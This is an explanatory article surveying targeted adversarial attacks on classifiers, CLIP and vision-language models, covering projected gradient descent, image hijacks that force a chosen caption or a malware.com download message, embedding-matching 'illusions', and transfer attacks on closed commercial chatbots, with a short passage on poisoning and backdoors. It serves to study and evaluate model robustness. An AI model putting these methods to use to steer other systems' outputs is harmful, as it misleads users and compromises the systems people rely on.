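# Targeted misclassification attacks on foundation models and their relation to backdoors

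## What is a targeted misclassification attack?

In a targeted misclassification attack, an attacker tries to make a machine-learning model give a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. The attacker usually alters the input, for example by giving a photograph a faint pattern that a person may overlook. Researchers have studied such attacks on image classifiers since 2013. The attacks also work on foundation models, the large models that developers pretrain on broad data and reuse for many tasks.

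In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu and Tang (2025) altered a photograph of a squirrel monkey behind wire mesh. VGG, an image classifier with a fixed list of 1,000 labels, gave "squirrel monkey" a probability of 79% for the original photograph. Xu and Tang then added a pattern meant to produce the label "hen", changing no pixel by more than 16/255 (about 6%) of the brightness range. VGG's top label became "hen", at 35%. Two commercial chatbots also misidentified the monkey in the altered photograph, with Claude 3.5 describing a young chicken or chick and GPT-4 describing a hen inside a cage. Xu and Tang had computed the pattern without using any of these three models.

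An untargeted attack, by contrast, succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. Xu and Tang also tried a pattern from an earlier method, CleanSheet, on the same photograph, again with "hen" as the target. Claude 3.5 answered that the picture showed a cat, so the targeted attack failed, although that answer would have been enough for an untargeted one.

Which of the two matters more depends on the use. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), a study of attacks that place words on images, counts every misclassification, on the ground that one road sign mistaken for another is dangerous whatever the label. A malware author, on the other hand, needs the specific answer "benign". (With only two possible labels the two goals coincide, since there is just one wrong answer to give.)

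### The objective

The attacker's problem is an optimisation problem:

minimise over δ: loss(f(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input. For an image, x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The perturbation δ is a list of the same length, which the attacker adds to x. The model is f, and t is the label the attacker has chosen. The loss measures how far the model's output is from t. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to t. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any number in the list, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any number may change. Every entry of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image.

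An untargeted attacker works under the same constraint but has a different goal, such as maximising the loss on the correct label. An attacker with full access to the model can solve either problem using the gradient, which gives the direction in which small pixel changes alter the loss fastest.

The budget limits how much each pixel changes but not how many pixels change, so usually nearly all of them do. Two other measures are the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole image, and the L0 distance, which is the number of altered pixels. None of these measures matches human perception exactly. Xu and Tang asked ten volunteers with expertise in the field to look at images altered at different budgets. At 16/255, the volunteers rated nearly all the images as normal and saw no pattern in 64.5% of them. At 32/255, the patterns were mostly perceptible.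 Changes within a budget of 16/255 are therefore small but not always invisible.

### Why targeting is harder

If a classifier has 1,000 labels, 999 of them are wrong for any given photograph. A targeted attacker needs the classifier to output a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attacker can settle for whichever is easiest to reach. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that an untargeted attack is in effect a shortcut for running the targeted attack against every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original photograph. So the smallest change that produces any wrong label is never larger than the smallest change that produces a particular one.

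They also measured the gap on Inception v3, an image classifier, using 1,000 correctly labelled photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes. With their own attack, the mean L2 change was 0.32 when any wrong label would do, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely label, and the attack succeeded on every image in all three cases. The fast gradient sign method, a cruder, single-step attack, succeeded on 100% of images without a target, 2% with a random target and none with the least likely label as the target.

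The ratio of 999 to 1 is a poor guide to the attacker's odds because the attacker is not guessing. Someone with full access and a good optimiser can still get a chosen label, but needs a change about three times as large as an untargeted attack does. With a weak optimiser, targeted attacks almost always fail. Success also depends on the target, so a success rate for one convenient label does not carry over to the others. Carlini and Wagner therefore report easy, average and hard targets separately.

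### The early history

The first work on these attacks in deep networks used targeted ones. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r, in L2 distance, that makes a classifier f assign a chosen label to the altered image x + r. They could not solve this exactly, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, this produced ordinary-looking pictures of different things, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples.

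They also found that an example made for one network often fooled another, even one trained on different data. However, that test counted any error, whether or not the second network gave the chosen label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the chosen label transferred too. Untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted examples made with existing methods almost never produced the chosen label on a new model. Computing the attack on several models at once improved targeted transfer, and the resulting images also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose workings the researchers could not see.

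*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner designed stronger attacks to defeat defensive distillation, a training procedure that had reportedly cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded every time against networks trained this way. On an unprotected ImageNet classifier, they could obtain any label they chose by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

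### How the models turn an image into an answer

Those classifiers had a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, takes its labels as text. It has two encoders, networks that turn an input into an embedding, a vector of numbers. One encoder reads images and the other reads text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N mismatched ones. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.)

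To classify a photograph, the user writes down the candidate labels, puts each into a sentence such as "A photo of a hen." and passes the sentences through the text encoder. The prediction is the label whose embedding lies closest in direction to that of the image:

F(x) = the label yₖ with the highest cos(E_I(x), E_T(yₖ))

where E_I is the image encoder and E_T the text encoder. This is zero-shot classification, because CLIP has had no training on that particular set of classes. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without any of the collection's 1.28 million labelled training images.

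CLIP multiplies similarities by a learned factor, which its developers capped at 100, before converting them to probabilities. At the cap, a label whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than another's is about 148 (e⁵) times as probable. A modest rotation of the image embedding can therefore move nearly all the probability from "squirrel monkey" to "hen". The attacker's target can also be any phrase that the text encoder accepts.

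The target can be a point in embedding space instead of a label. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) defines a targeted attack on an image encoder as one that moves the embedding to a chosen point, and an untargeted attack as one that pushes it away from its original position. The paper's experiments cover the untargeted kind. The definition is useful because many applications share one encoder, and all of them receive the displaced embedding.

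Those applications include vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) describes their three usual parts: a pretrained image encoder (in several models CLIP's own), a language model, and a projector that maps the encoder's output into the language model's embedding space. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model family has this structure. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a two-layer network compresses each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token, a vector that the language model processes alongside the vectors for words. Other connections carry features from three levels of the encoder into the language model's first three layers.

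Its successor, Qwen3.5, learned from text, images and video together from the start. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which builds on Qwen3.5, still describes the same route, in which a vision encoder produces visual tokens that join the stream of text. In all these designs, the pixels influence the answer only through the encoder. An attacker who can make the encoder's output for a monkey resemble its output for a hen therefore has a good chance of getting the language model to answer "hen" without changing that model.

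### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that yield the attacker's chosen answer. This is easy to count for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but papers count under different conditions. Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change had to be, and also reported the size of the change. Xu and Tang set a maximum change first and then counted successes within it. A 100% rate under the first convention therefore cannot be compared with a rate measured at a limit of 16/255.

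When a model answers in free text, an evaluation also needs a rule for deciding which answers count as the target class. A chatbot that sees the altered monkey may answer "a hen", "a young chicken", "a monkey next to a hen" or "a monkey with a strange overlay", and it may be unclear which of these are misclassifications as "hen". *Guessing Smart* (2018) reports an early version of this problem in an attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returns labels from a vocabulary the attacker does not know. The attack aimed to get an image of a person labelled as a bear. It counted as successful if the top label contained "bear", so "grizzly bear" passed, and if words such as "face" and "person" appeared nowhere in the output.

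Xu and Tang asked each chatbot to "concisely classify what is in this image" and sorted the replies into five groups:

- only the target class
- both the true class and the target
- some third class
- both classes, with the target recognised as an unnatural layer over the picture
- only the true class

They counted the first two groups as successes, which gives a success rate of 54% for GPT-4o. Only 16% of its replies named the target alone. The other 38 points come from replies that mentioned both the hen and what the photograph actually showed, such as the monkey. The 54% and 16% figures describe rather different degrees of control, so a success rate for a vision-language model means little without its scoring rule.

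### What the attacker can reach

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For targeted misclassification, the main positions are these:

| Position | What the attacker can do | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Read the weights and compute gradients through the model | White-box attack |
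| Queries only | Send inputs and observe the answers | Black-box or query-based attack |
| Surrogates only | Compute the attack on other, accessible models and apply it unchanged | Transfer attack |
| Some training data | Insert chosen examples before the model learns from them | Poisoning |
| The weights | Train or edit the model before others use it | Backdoor through altered weights |

The term "black-box" causes some confusion. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) uses it for an attacker who sees pairs of inputs and outputs, whereas Liu and colleagues apply it to a transfer attack. The two kinds of attack require very different numbers of queries. Xu and Tang say that leading methods for a targeted attack using only the model's final label need more than 10,000 queries, and cite a newer method that needs 5,000 and succeeds on 36% to 48% of ImageNet images. The person-to-bear attack took 346 queries,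 though its pattern remained visible. A transfer attack takes no queries to compute, but it is difficult to keep the chosen label on an unfamiliar model.

A surrogate model is an accessible model that an attacker uses in place of the real victim. The monkey picture was made this way, with a CLIP model as the only surrogate. It also used a universal perturbation, a single fixed change that has the intended effect on most inputs an attacker adds it to. For a universal perturbation, δ in the objective above must lower the average loss over many images, whereas an ordinary attack computes a new δ for each image.

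Poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change what the model learns. It can create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only with a particular trigger, such as a pattern, a word or a concept. A model with a "hen" backdoor labels the monkey correctly unless the picture contains the trigger, in which case it labels the monkey "hen". The attacks described so far search for a perturbation δ and leave the model f unchanged, whereas a backdoor attacker changes f, through poisoned data or directly in the weights, so that the trigger yields the target t.

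## How does an attacker with full access to a model choose its output?

Many developers publish their models' weights, which gives anyone full access. An attacker can then use the gradient to search directly for a perturbation that produces the chosen answer.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. To turn the squirrel monkey into a "hen", an attacker would proceed as follows:

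1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss for "hen".
3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient, which has one number for each colour value in the image. A positive number means that raising the value slightly would raise the loss.
4. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
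5. Bring any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or once the model answers "hen".

In symbols, one round is

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(xₖ), t)))

The clipping in step 5 is the "projection" in the method's name. Suppose ε is 16/255, α is 2/255 and one pixel value starts at 100/255. If every gradient step raises it, the value reaches 116/255 after eight rounds, and clipping then keeps it there. An untargeted attack changes the minus sign to a plus and replaces t with the correct label.

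The fast gradient sign method is a single round of this procedure with a step as large as the whole budget. The gradient describes the loss only near the current image, so one large step can easily fail to produce the label the attacker wants. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step and can adjust the direction of the next one.

A search like this could get stuck in a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, and repeated this for several images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations but with nearly the same loss, so the starting point hardly mattered. These tests used small images and untargeted attacks. Forcing a model to output a whole chosen sentence takes far more rounds, as the caption experiments below show.

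### A worked example on CLIP

Suppose CLIP, with its similarity factor at the cap of 100, must choose among three labels for a photograph of a dog. The attacker wants it to choose "ship" and uses PGD to raise that label's cosine similarity from 0.18 to 0.33. For simplicity, the other two similarities stay fixed.

| Label | Cosine before | Probability before | Cosine after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
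| dog | 0.30 | 99.995% | 0.30 | 4.7% |
| cat | 0.20 | 0.005% | 0.20 | 0.0002% |
| ship | 0.18 | 0.0006% | 0.33 | 95.3% |

The difference between two labels' scores determines the ratio of their probabilities. Before the attack, "dog" has a score of 30 and "ship" has a score of 18, so "dog" is e¹², or about 163,000, times as probable as "ship". Afterwards, "ship" has a score of 33 and is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "dog". The cross-entropy loss for "ship" falls from 12 to 0.05.

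These numbers are illustrative, but their scale is realistic. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) reports a mean cosine of only 0.29 between photographs and their correct labels in ImageBind, an encoder that extends CLIP's embedding space to sound and other kinds of input. In the example, the angle between the image and "ship" shrinks from about 80 to 71 degrees. The image embedding is still far from "ship", but it is now closer to "ship" than to "dog", so the classifier outputs "ship".

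### Raising the probability of chosen words

A vision-language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in the simplest setting it outputs the token with the highest logit. Choosing each token is therefore a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a possible label, and an attacker can run PGD on it.

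NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* works through an example with a single target token. Given a picture of a red traffic light and the fixed prompt "should I stop or go?", PaliGemma 2 originally outputs "stop". The attack's loss is the logit for "stop" minus the logit for "go". After four steps, "stop" still had the higher logit, at 13.1 against 11.8. By step 8 "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and by step 20 by 13.7 to 5.6, which makes "go" about 3,400 times as probable as "stop". Most of the change came from lowering the logit for "stop". The same procedure also made the model output "eject", a word the designer of a stop-or-go system might never have planned for. The demonstration uses only one picture, so it gives no success rate.

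For a longer answer, the attacker adds up the losses of all the tokens:

loss = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, x + δ)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the chosen answer. Each term measures how improbable the next token of that answer is under the model, given the earlier ones.

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, used this loss on OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters that writes captions for photographs. They assumed a malicious website whose pictures mislead honest users, so they kept the perturbation budgets very small. An attack counted as successful only if the output contained the exact target caption. With 500 steps of a PGD variant, "Please reset your password" appeared for 52% of photographs at a budget of 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. A longer target requires the same perturbation to produce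 more tokens. "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" appeared for 4% of photographs at the smaller budget and 84% at the larger one.

OpenFlamingo can also take a few example pictures with captions before the one it has to describe. With four examples and a budget of 1/255, altering only the last picture produced the password caption 53% of the time. Altering the examples as well raised the rate to 86%.

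Schlarmann and Hein varied the number of steps in a separate test on 100 photographs, again with a budget of 1/255. The right-hand column gives the CIDEr score after an untargeted attack with the same number of steps. CIDEr measures how closely captions agree with human ones. OpenFlamingo scored about 84 without an attack, on a larger sample.

| Steps | Targeted attack: chosen caption appears | Untargeted attack: CIDEr score |
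|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 73.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 38.6 |
| 100 | 12% | 19.4 |
| 500 | 56% | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 11.3 |
| 5,000 | 83% | 7.5 |

Ten steps ruined many captions but never produced the chosen one. Carlini and Wagner measured the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks by the size of the change to the input, whereas here the gap is in the amount of computation. A low targeted success rate may therefore only mean that the attacker stopped too early. Schlarmann and Hein used 500 steps in their main tests because limited computing resources ruled out more.

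Those attacks assumed a known prompt. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for a single image that would make a model produce a chosen sentence whatever the user asked. They used a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, and the target sentence told the user to download a guide from malware.com. They summed the loss over instructions from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000, so that the image could not rely on any particular question. They then tested the image on 1,000 held-out instructions and counted a success only if the output matched the target exactly. Success reached 100% in some settings, though no image worked under the tightest limit on changes to the image. Computing one image took up to 12 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, but an attacker only has to do this once and can then use the image in any conversation with that model.

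### Moving the embedding to a chosen point

The second objective leaves the final answer out of the calculation. The attacker picks a target, such as the phrase "A photo of a hen.", and moves the embedding of the image towards the embedding of the target. Zhang and colleagues minimise

loss = 1 − cos(E_I(x + δ), E_T(t))

where E_I is the image encoder and E_T the text encoder, as before. They call the resulting inputs adversarial illusions. Their main test on images took 100 ImageNet photographs, gave each a random target label and ran 7,500 steps of PGD against ImageBind. With a budget of just 1/255, the mean cosine with the target label rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and ImageBind chose the target for 93% of the images. At 16/255 the figures were 0.96 and 100%. Unaltered photographs averaged only 0.29 with their own labels, and ImageBind classified 67% of them correctly. The altered pictures thus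 matched their false labels much better than real photographs matched their true ones.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the application that will use the embedding. Zhang and colleagues passed the displaced embeddings to a program that generates images from ImageBind embeddings, and had a separate classifier label the results. The classifier gave the attacker's target label to 64% of these images, while it gave the original label to 42% of images generated from unaltered photographs. It never gave the target label to the altered photographs themselves, because the perturbation was fitted to ImageBind and not to the classifier.

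They also aligned thermal images with the text "A criminal with a gun" and passed the embeddings to PandaGPT, a language model that accepts ImageBind embeddings. About two-thirds of its descriptions mentioned something unsafe, while none of its descriptions of the original images did. Any unsafe content counted, so this test is looser than one that requires the target itself.

How far an attack must move the embedding depends on the application. In a version of the attack that used only queries, a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the target fooled zero-shot classification nearly every time, but almost none of the generated images showed the target. When more queries raised the similarity to 0.37, 38% of the images did. A classifier chooses the target if it scores higher than the other labels, while a generator must recover the content from the embedding alone. Success at zero-shot classification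 is therefore weak evidence that an attack will control a system that generates text or images.

Matching an image's embedding to that of a text does not work on every model. Bailey and colleagues report that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this with a text prompt in a vision-language model and could not get close enough to change the model's behaviour much. Bailey and colleagues got the same result in their own informal trials. They attribute this to the modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to lie in separate regions. ImageBind is trained to pull the embeddings of matching inputs together, which may be why the approach succeeds there. Bailey and colleagues instead trained an image so that LLaVA's token probabilities matched those it gives when the prompt contains an instruction to treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. With this method, the attacker does not have to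 write a false answer to every possible question.

The choice between the two objectives depends on what the attacker knows and wants. Forcing chosen words requires gradients through the whole model, including the language model, and the attacker must either know the prompt or train against many prompts. Moving an embedding requires only the encoder and a target, and the same image can mislead a search engine, a classifier and a chatbot built later, but the attacker loses control over the wording. A displaced embedding may lead a chatbot to describe a hen, but it is a poor way to make the chatbot print a particular web address.

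Full access also lets the attacker optimise against a known defence. Compressing images as JPEG files before encoding cut the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' attack on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. When they added an approximation of JPEG compression to the PGD loop, success against the protected encoder rose to 88%. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) reports near-zero attack success after rebuilding each image with a generative model, but the JPEG result suggests that any such defence should be tested against attacks designed to defeat it.

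### How damage to a shared encoder spreads

Two studies from 2025 provide the broadest evidence on applications that share an encoder, and every attack they propose is untargeted. They show that displacing an embedding disrupts many tasks, but not that an attacker can choose the result in each one.

Pulfer and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD to push an image's embedding away from its original direction, without using any label or application. They held the average change (as a root mean square) to 1% of the brightness range. The main results were:

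| Task | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | DINOv2 | Accuracy | 96.3% | 0.1% |
| Segmentation | DINOv2 | Overlap with the true regions | 81.4% | 11.6% |
| Image retrieval, easy queries | DINOv2 | Mean average precision | 82.1% | 0.6% |
| Zero-shot classification | CLIP | Accuracy | 56.0% | 0.03% |
| Captioning | PaliGemma | CIDEr | 131.4 | 16.4 |

DINOv2 is an encoder trained on images without labels. A single attack on the encoder damaged both classification and segmentation, which means assigning a class to every pixel, and it nearly matched the specialised attack on each task. It displaced the vectors for individual image patches, on which both tasks depend. An attack built specifically for segmentation did slightly more damage to segmentation but left classification accuracy at 41%. Question answering was less affected, with PaliGemma's accuracy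 on yes-or-no questions falling only from 96% to 76%, perhaps because such questions are easy to guess.

Companies often adapt a public encoder to their own task, and Pulfer and colleagues tested whether this protects against attacks. They computed the attack on the public DINOv2 and applied it to adapted versions. Classification accuracy under attack was 92% after all the weights were retrained, but 10% after LoRA, a lighter method that trains small additions and leaves the original weights unchanged. An attacker who downloads the public encoder therefore has something close to full access to a lightly adapted one, at least for an untargeted attack.

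Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked a different part of the encoder, its attention mechanism, in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*. Through attention, each patch of an image draws on information from other patches, with a weight for each. Their loss lowers the overlap between the last layer's weights for the original image and its weights for the altered image, so that the encoder relies on less relevant patches. They tested this loss alone, a loss that moves the embedding, and the two combined.

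With a budget of 8/255, the combined attack cut CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 0%. The separate losses reveal a pattern. In retrieval and classification, moving the embedding did more damage than disturbing attention. Captioning and segmentation suffered more from the attention attack. The CIDEr score of BLIP-2, a captioning model, fell from 129 to 19 when the attack moved the embedding and to 8 when it disturbed attention. Silva and colleagues explain that these tasks depend on where things are in the picture, while classification needs only an overall summary. The explanation is plausible, but either loss alone was enough to wreck most of the tasks, so the difference has little practical importance for an attacker. (The paper describes two of the methods it compares against as "targeted", apparently because they use the correct label. In its tests, any wrong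 answer counts.)

The evidence for targeted damage across tasks is narrower and comes mostly from Zhang and colleagues. Besides their image results, they altered sound clips so that each retrieved a caption the attacker chose, which worked for 99% of clips on ImageBind at a moderate budget. None of these experiments made an encoder produce a chosen segmentation map. That would require setting the vectors of many patches separately, which is much harder than reaching one point in embedding space.

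### Several chosen answers from one perturbation

A self-driving car or robot makes a sequence of decisions from a stream of images, and one mistake may do little harm if the next decision corrects it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Hijacking MLLMs' Decision Chain via One Perturbation*, asked whether a single fixed perturbation could cause different errors depending on what the camera shows. In their example, the same perturbation makes a model mistake a non-motorised lane sign for a motorised lane sign, and a pedestrian for a plastic bag.

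The perturbation is a visible frame around the picture, 6 pixels wide on a 300 × 300 image, whose pixels the attacker can set freely. For the main test, Li and colleagues picked up to nine ImageNet classes and gave each a random one-word target. They optimised the frame on 50 images per class and tested it on 20 others. The prompt was always "Describe this image", and an answer counted only if it matched the target exactly.

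The SORT method adds a second term to the loss on the chosen tokens. Early attempts often produced a target that belonged to another class, or a mixture of two targets. The extra term penalises the perturbation unless the right target is more probable than the others by a set margin. SORT also runs the search on pixel values after the model's standard rescaling, which mattered more than the extra term. On Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, the success rate with five targets fell from 66% to zero without this change.

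With five targets, the frame succeeded on 66% of test images for Qwen2.5-VL, 63% for LLaVA-1.5 and 80% for InternVL3. With nine targets, the rates were 31%, 42% and 48%. The advantage over earlier work varied widely between models. When Li and colleagues adapted the method of Bailey and colleagues to five targets, its success rate was 3% on Qwen2.5-VL but 76% on InternVL3.

The frame is a fixed pattern, but its effect depends on the content of the picture. Li and colleagues found that the frame moved LLaVA's internal features for all the pictures into one region, far from where they would normally lie. Within that region, pictures of different classes still formed separate groups. The researchers suggest that the frame shifts all the pictures by a large, common amount, that the content adds a small deflection, and that the search finds a place where each deflection leads to a different target.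 On this account, the model still recognises the content, and the attacker changes only which word the model outputs for it.

These results are far from showing that an attacker could hijack a car. Li and colleagues scored each image separately, so 66% is the success rate for one decision. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would control all five decisions in a sequence only about 13% of the time. Average success was 62% on images from real driving videos, but the training and test images were similar and came from the same short scenes, so an attacker would need footage of the route in advance. For one model, success also depended on the wording of the prompt. After training on 50 prompts, average success on 10 new ones was 84% for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, but 14% for LLaVA. The attack also requires full access to the model in the car, since a frame made for one of the three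 models did not work on the others. Li and colleagues did not test a printed frame with a real camera, where lighting and motion blur would change the pattern.

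## Can an altered image steer a closed model the attacker cannot inspect?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their main commercial models, so an attacker cannot compute gradients through GPT, Claude or Gemini. The attacker can instead use surrogate models with public weights to mount a transfer attack.

Since 2025, altered images have more often made closed models give the wrong answer the attacker chose. Earlier attacks could cause a wrong answer, but seldom the chosen one. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested an attack called IAU-FOA on six commercial models. On average, the models described the attacker's chosen content in 75% of attempts. This rate reflects the scoring rule and the choice of images as well as the attacker's control over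 the models. IAU-FOA and its predecessors compute a new perturbation for each image, which is easier than finding one that works on any image.

### Why targeted transfer used to fail

A perturbation computed on one model depends on exactly where that model's boundaries between labels lie, and another model's boundaries lie elsewhere. An untargeted attack often still works on the second model because it only has to push the image out of the region for "monkey", in any direction, whereas a targeted attack has to move the image into the region for "hen" on a model the attacker cannot inspect. This is why Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that chosen labels almost never transferred.

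In AttackVLM (2023), the attacker picks a target picture, such as a photograph of a hen, and alters another image so that its embedding moves towards the target's. The embeddings come from two surrogate models, CLIP and BLIP, both trained on images and text. Matching the image to a picture transferred better than matching it to a phrase, and most later attacks on vision-language models have kept this approach.

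AttackVLM transferred to open models such as LLaVA, but it has almost no effect on current commercial ones. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested it on GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's current flagship), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it succeeded on at most 3% of images. In 2023, SSA-CWA, which computed each perturbation on several surrogate models at once, had a 22% success rate on Google's Bard.

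Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined why such attacks failed. The perturbations looked like evenly spread noise, with no recognisable detail from the target picture. Many of the closed models' answers were vague, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract". When SSA-CWA failed, 21% of GPT-4o's answers and 75% of Gemini 2.0's were vague. In those cases the perturbation had disrupted the model's description of the image without giving it a new subject.

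Li and colleagues compared matching methods and found that aligning the whole altered image with the whole target picture gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the commercial models. The perturbation had overfitted the surrogates, much as a statistical model can fit its training data too closely to predict anything new. Reducing the loss further on the surrogates therefore does not make the attack transfer better. The later methods are all designed to keep the perturbation from relying on features that only the surrogates share.

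### Matching crops instead of whole images

Li and colleagues' method, M-Attack, changes one part of the procedure. At every step, it cuts out a random region covering between half and all of the altered image, enlarges it to full size, and moves its embedding towards that of the target picture or a random crop of the target. Since each region has to resemble the target on its own, the perturbation cannot depend on one arrangement of pixels across the whole image. Instead, details of the target build up, especially near the centre, where most crops overlap.

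M-Attack averages the similarity over three CLIP encoders, each of which divides images into patches of a different size. Li and colleagues reported that it succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on M-Attack, found a flaw in the method. Its gradients from successive steps were nearly at right angles, even when the crops used in those steps shared most of their pixels. The encoders cut every image into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting a crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch and alters the gradient sharply. As a result, much of the progress made in one step did not carry over to the next.

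M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over ten crops at each step, adds two images similar to the target as extra targets, and carries part of the earlier gradients forward. The cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from almost 0 to about 0.2. The full method succeeded on GPT-6 Astra 68% of the time in a test of its components on 100 image pairs. Using a single crop per step lowered the rate to 57%, and also removing the extra targets lowered it to 49%. Dropping the earlier gradients made no clear difference (70%).

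The choice of surrogates can matter more than any of these refinements. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 on different sets of encoders:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Four CLIP encoders, mixed patch sizes | 99% | 67% | 97% |

An attacker who used only the 14-pixel encoders might have wrongly concluded that Claude 3.7 was robust. Using a mixed set of encoders avoids this mistake. However, Zhao and colleagues chose their final set by testing candidates on the closed models. Many queries therefore helped them design the attack, although computing an individual image requires none.

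MPCAttack (2026) mixes different kinds of model as well as patch sizes, combining three CLIP encoders with DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model. When Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to their own four encoders, M-Attack-V2's success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Matching patches by optimal transport

CLIP's image encoder produces one vector summarising the whole picture and one for each patch. Earlier attacks matched only the summary vectors of the altered and target images. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, argued that this ignores detail which other models also rely on. Their FOA-Attack also matches the patch vectors. It first groups similar patch vectors into a few clusters, so a monkey's body might form one cluster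 and wire mesh another. It then determines which cluster of the altered image should resemble which cluster of the target.

It does this with optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to move goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. Each warehouse must ship all its stock, and each shop must receive its full order. The warehouses are the clusters of the altered image, and the shops are the clusters of the target picture. The cost of shipping from a warehouse to a shop is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two clusters.

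Suppose the target picture shows a hen on straw, and the costs are as follows:

| Cluster in the altered image | Cost to "hen" | Cost to "straw" |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey's body | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Wire mesh | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Each cluster holds half the goods. Sending the body to the hen and the mesh to the straw costs 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The opposite pairing costs 0.65, so the cheaper plan pairs the body with the hen. If each cluster simply went to its nearest counterpart, both would go to the hen and nothing in the altered image would come to resemble the straw. The general problem is

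minimise over P: Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)), with every row and every column of P adding up to 1/K

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the cluster centres of the altered and target images, K is the number of clusters in each image, and Pᵢⱼ is the amount sent from aᵢ to bⱼ. The algorithm that finds the transport plan P also includes a smoothing term, which sends some of the goods along costlier routes. The attack then changes the pixels to reduce the total cost, computes a new plan for the changed image, and repeats.

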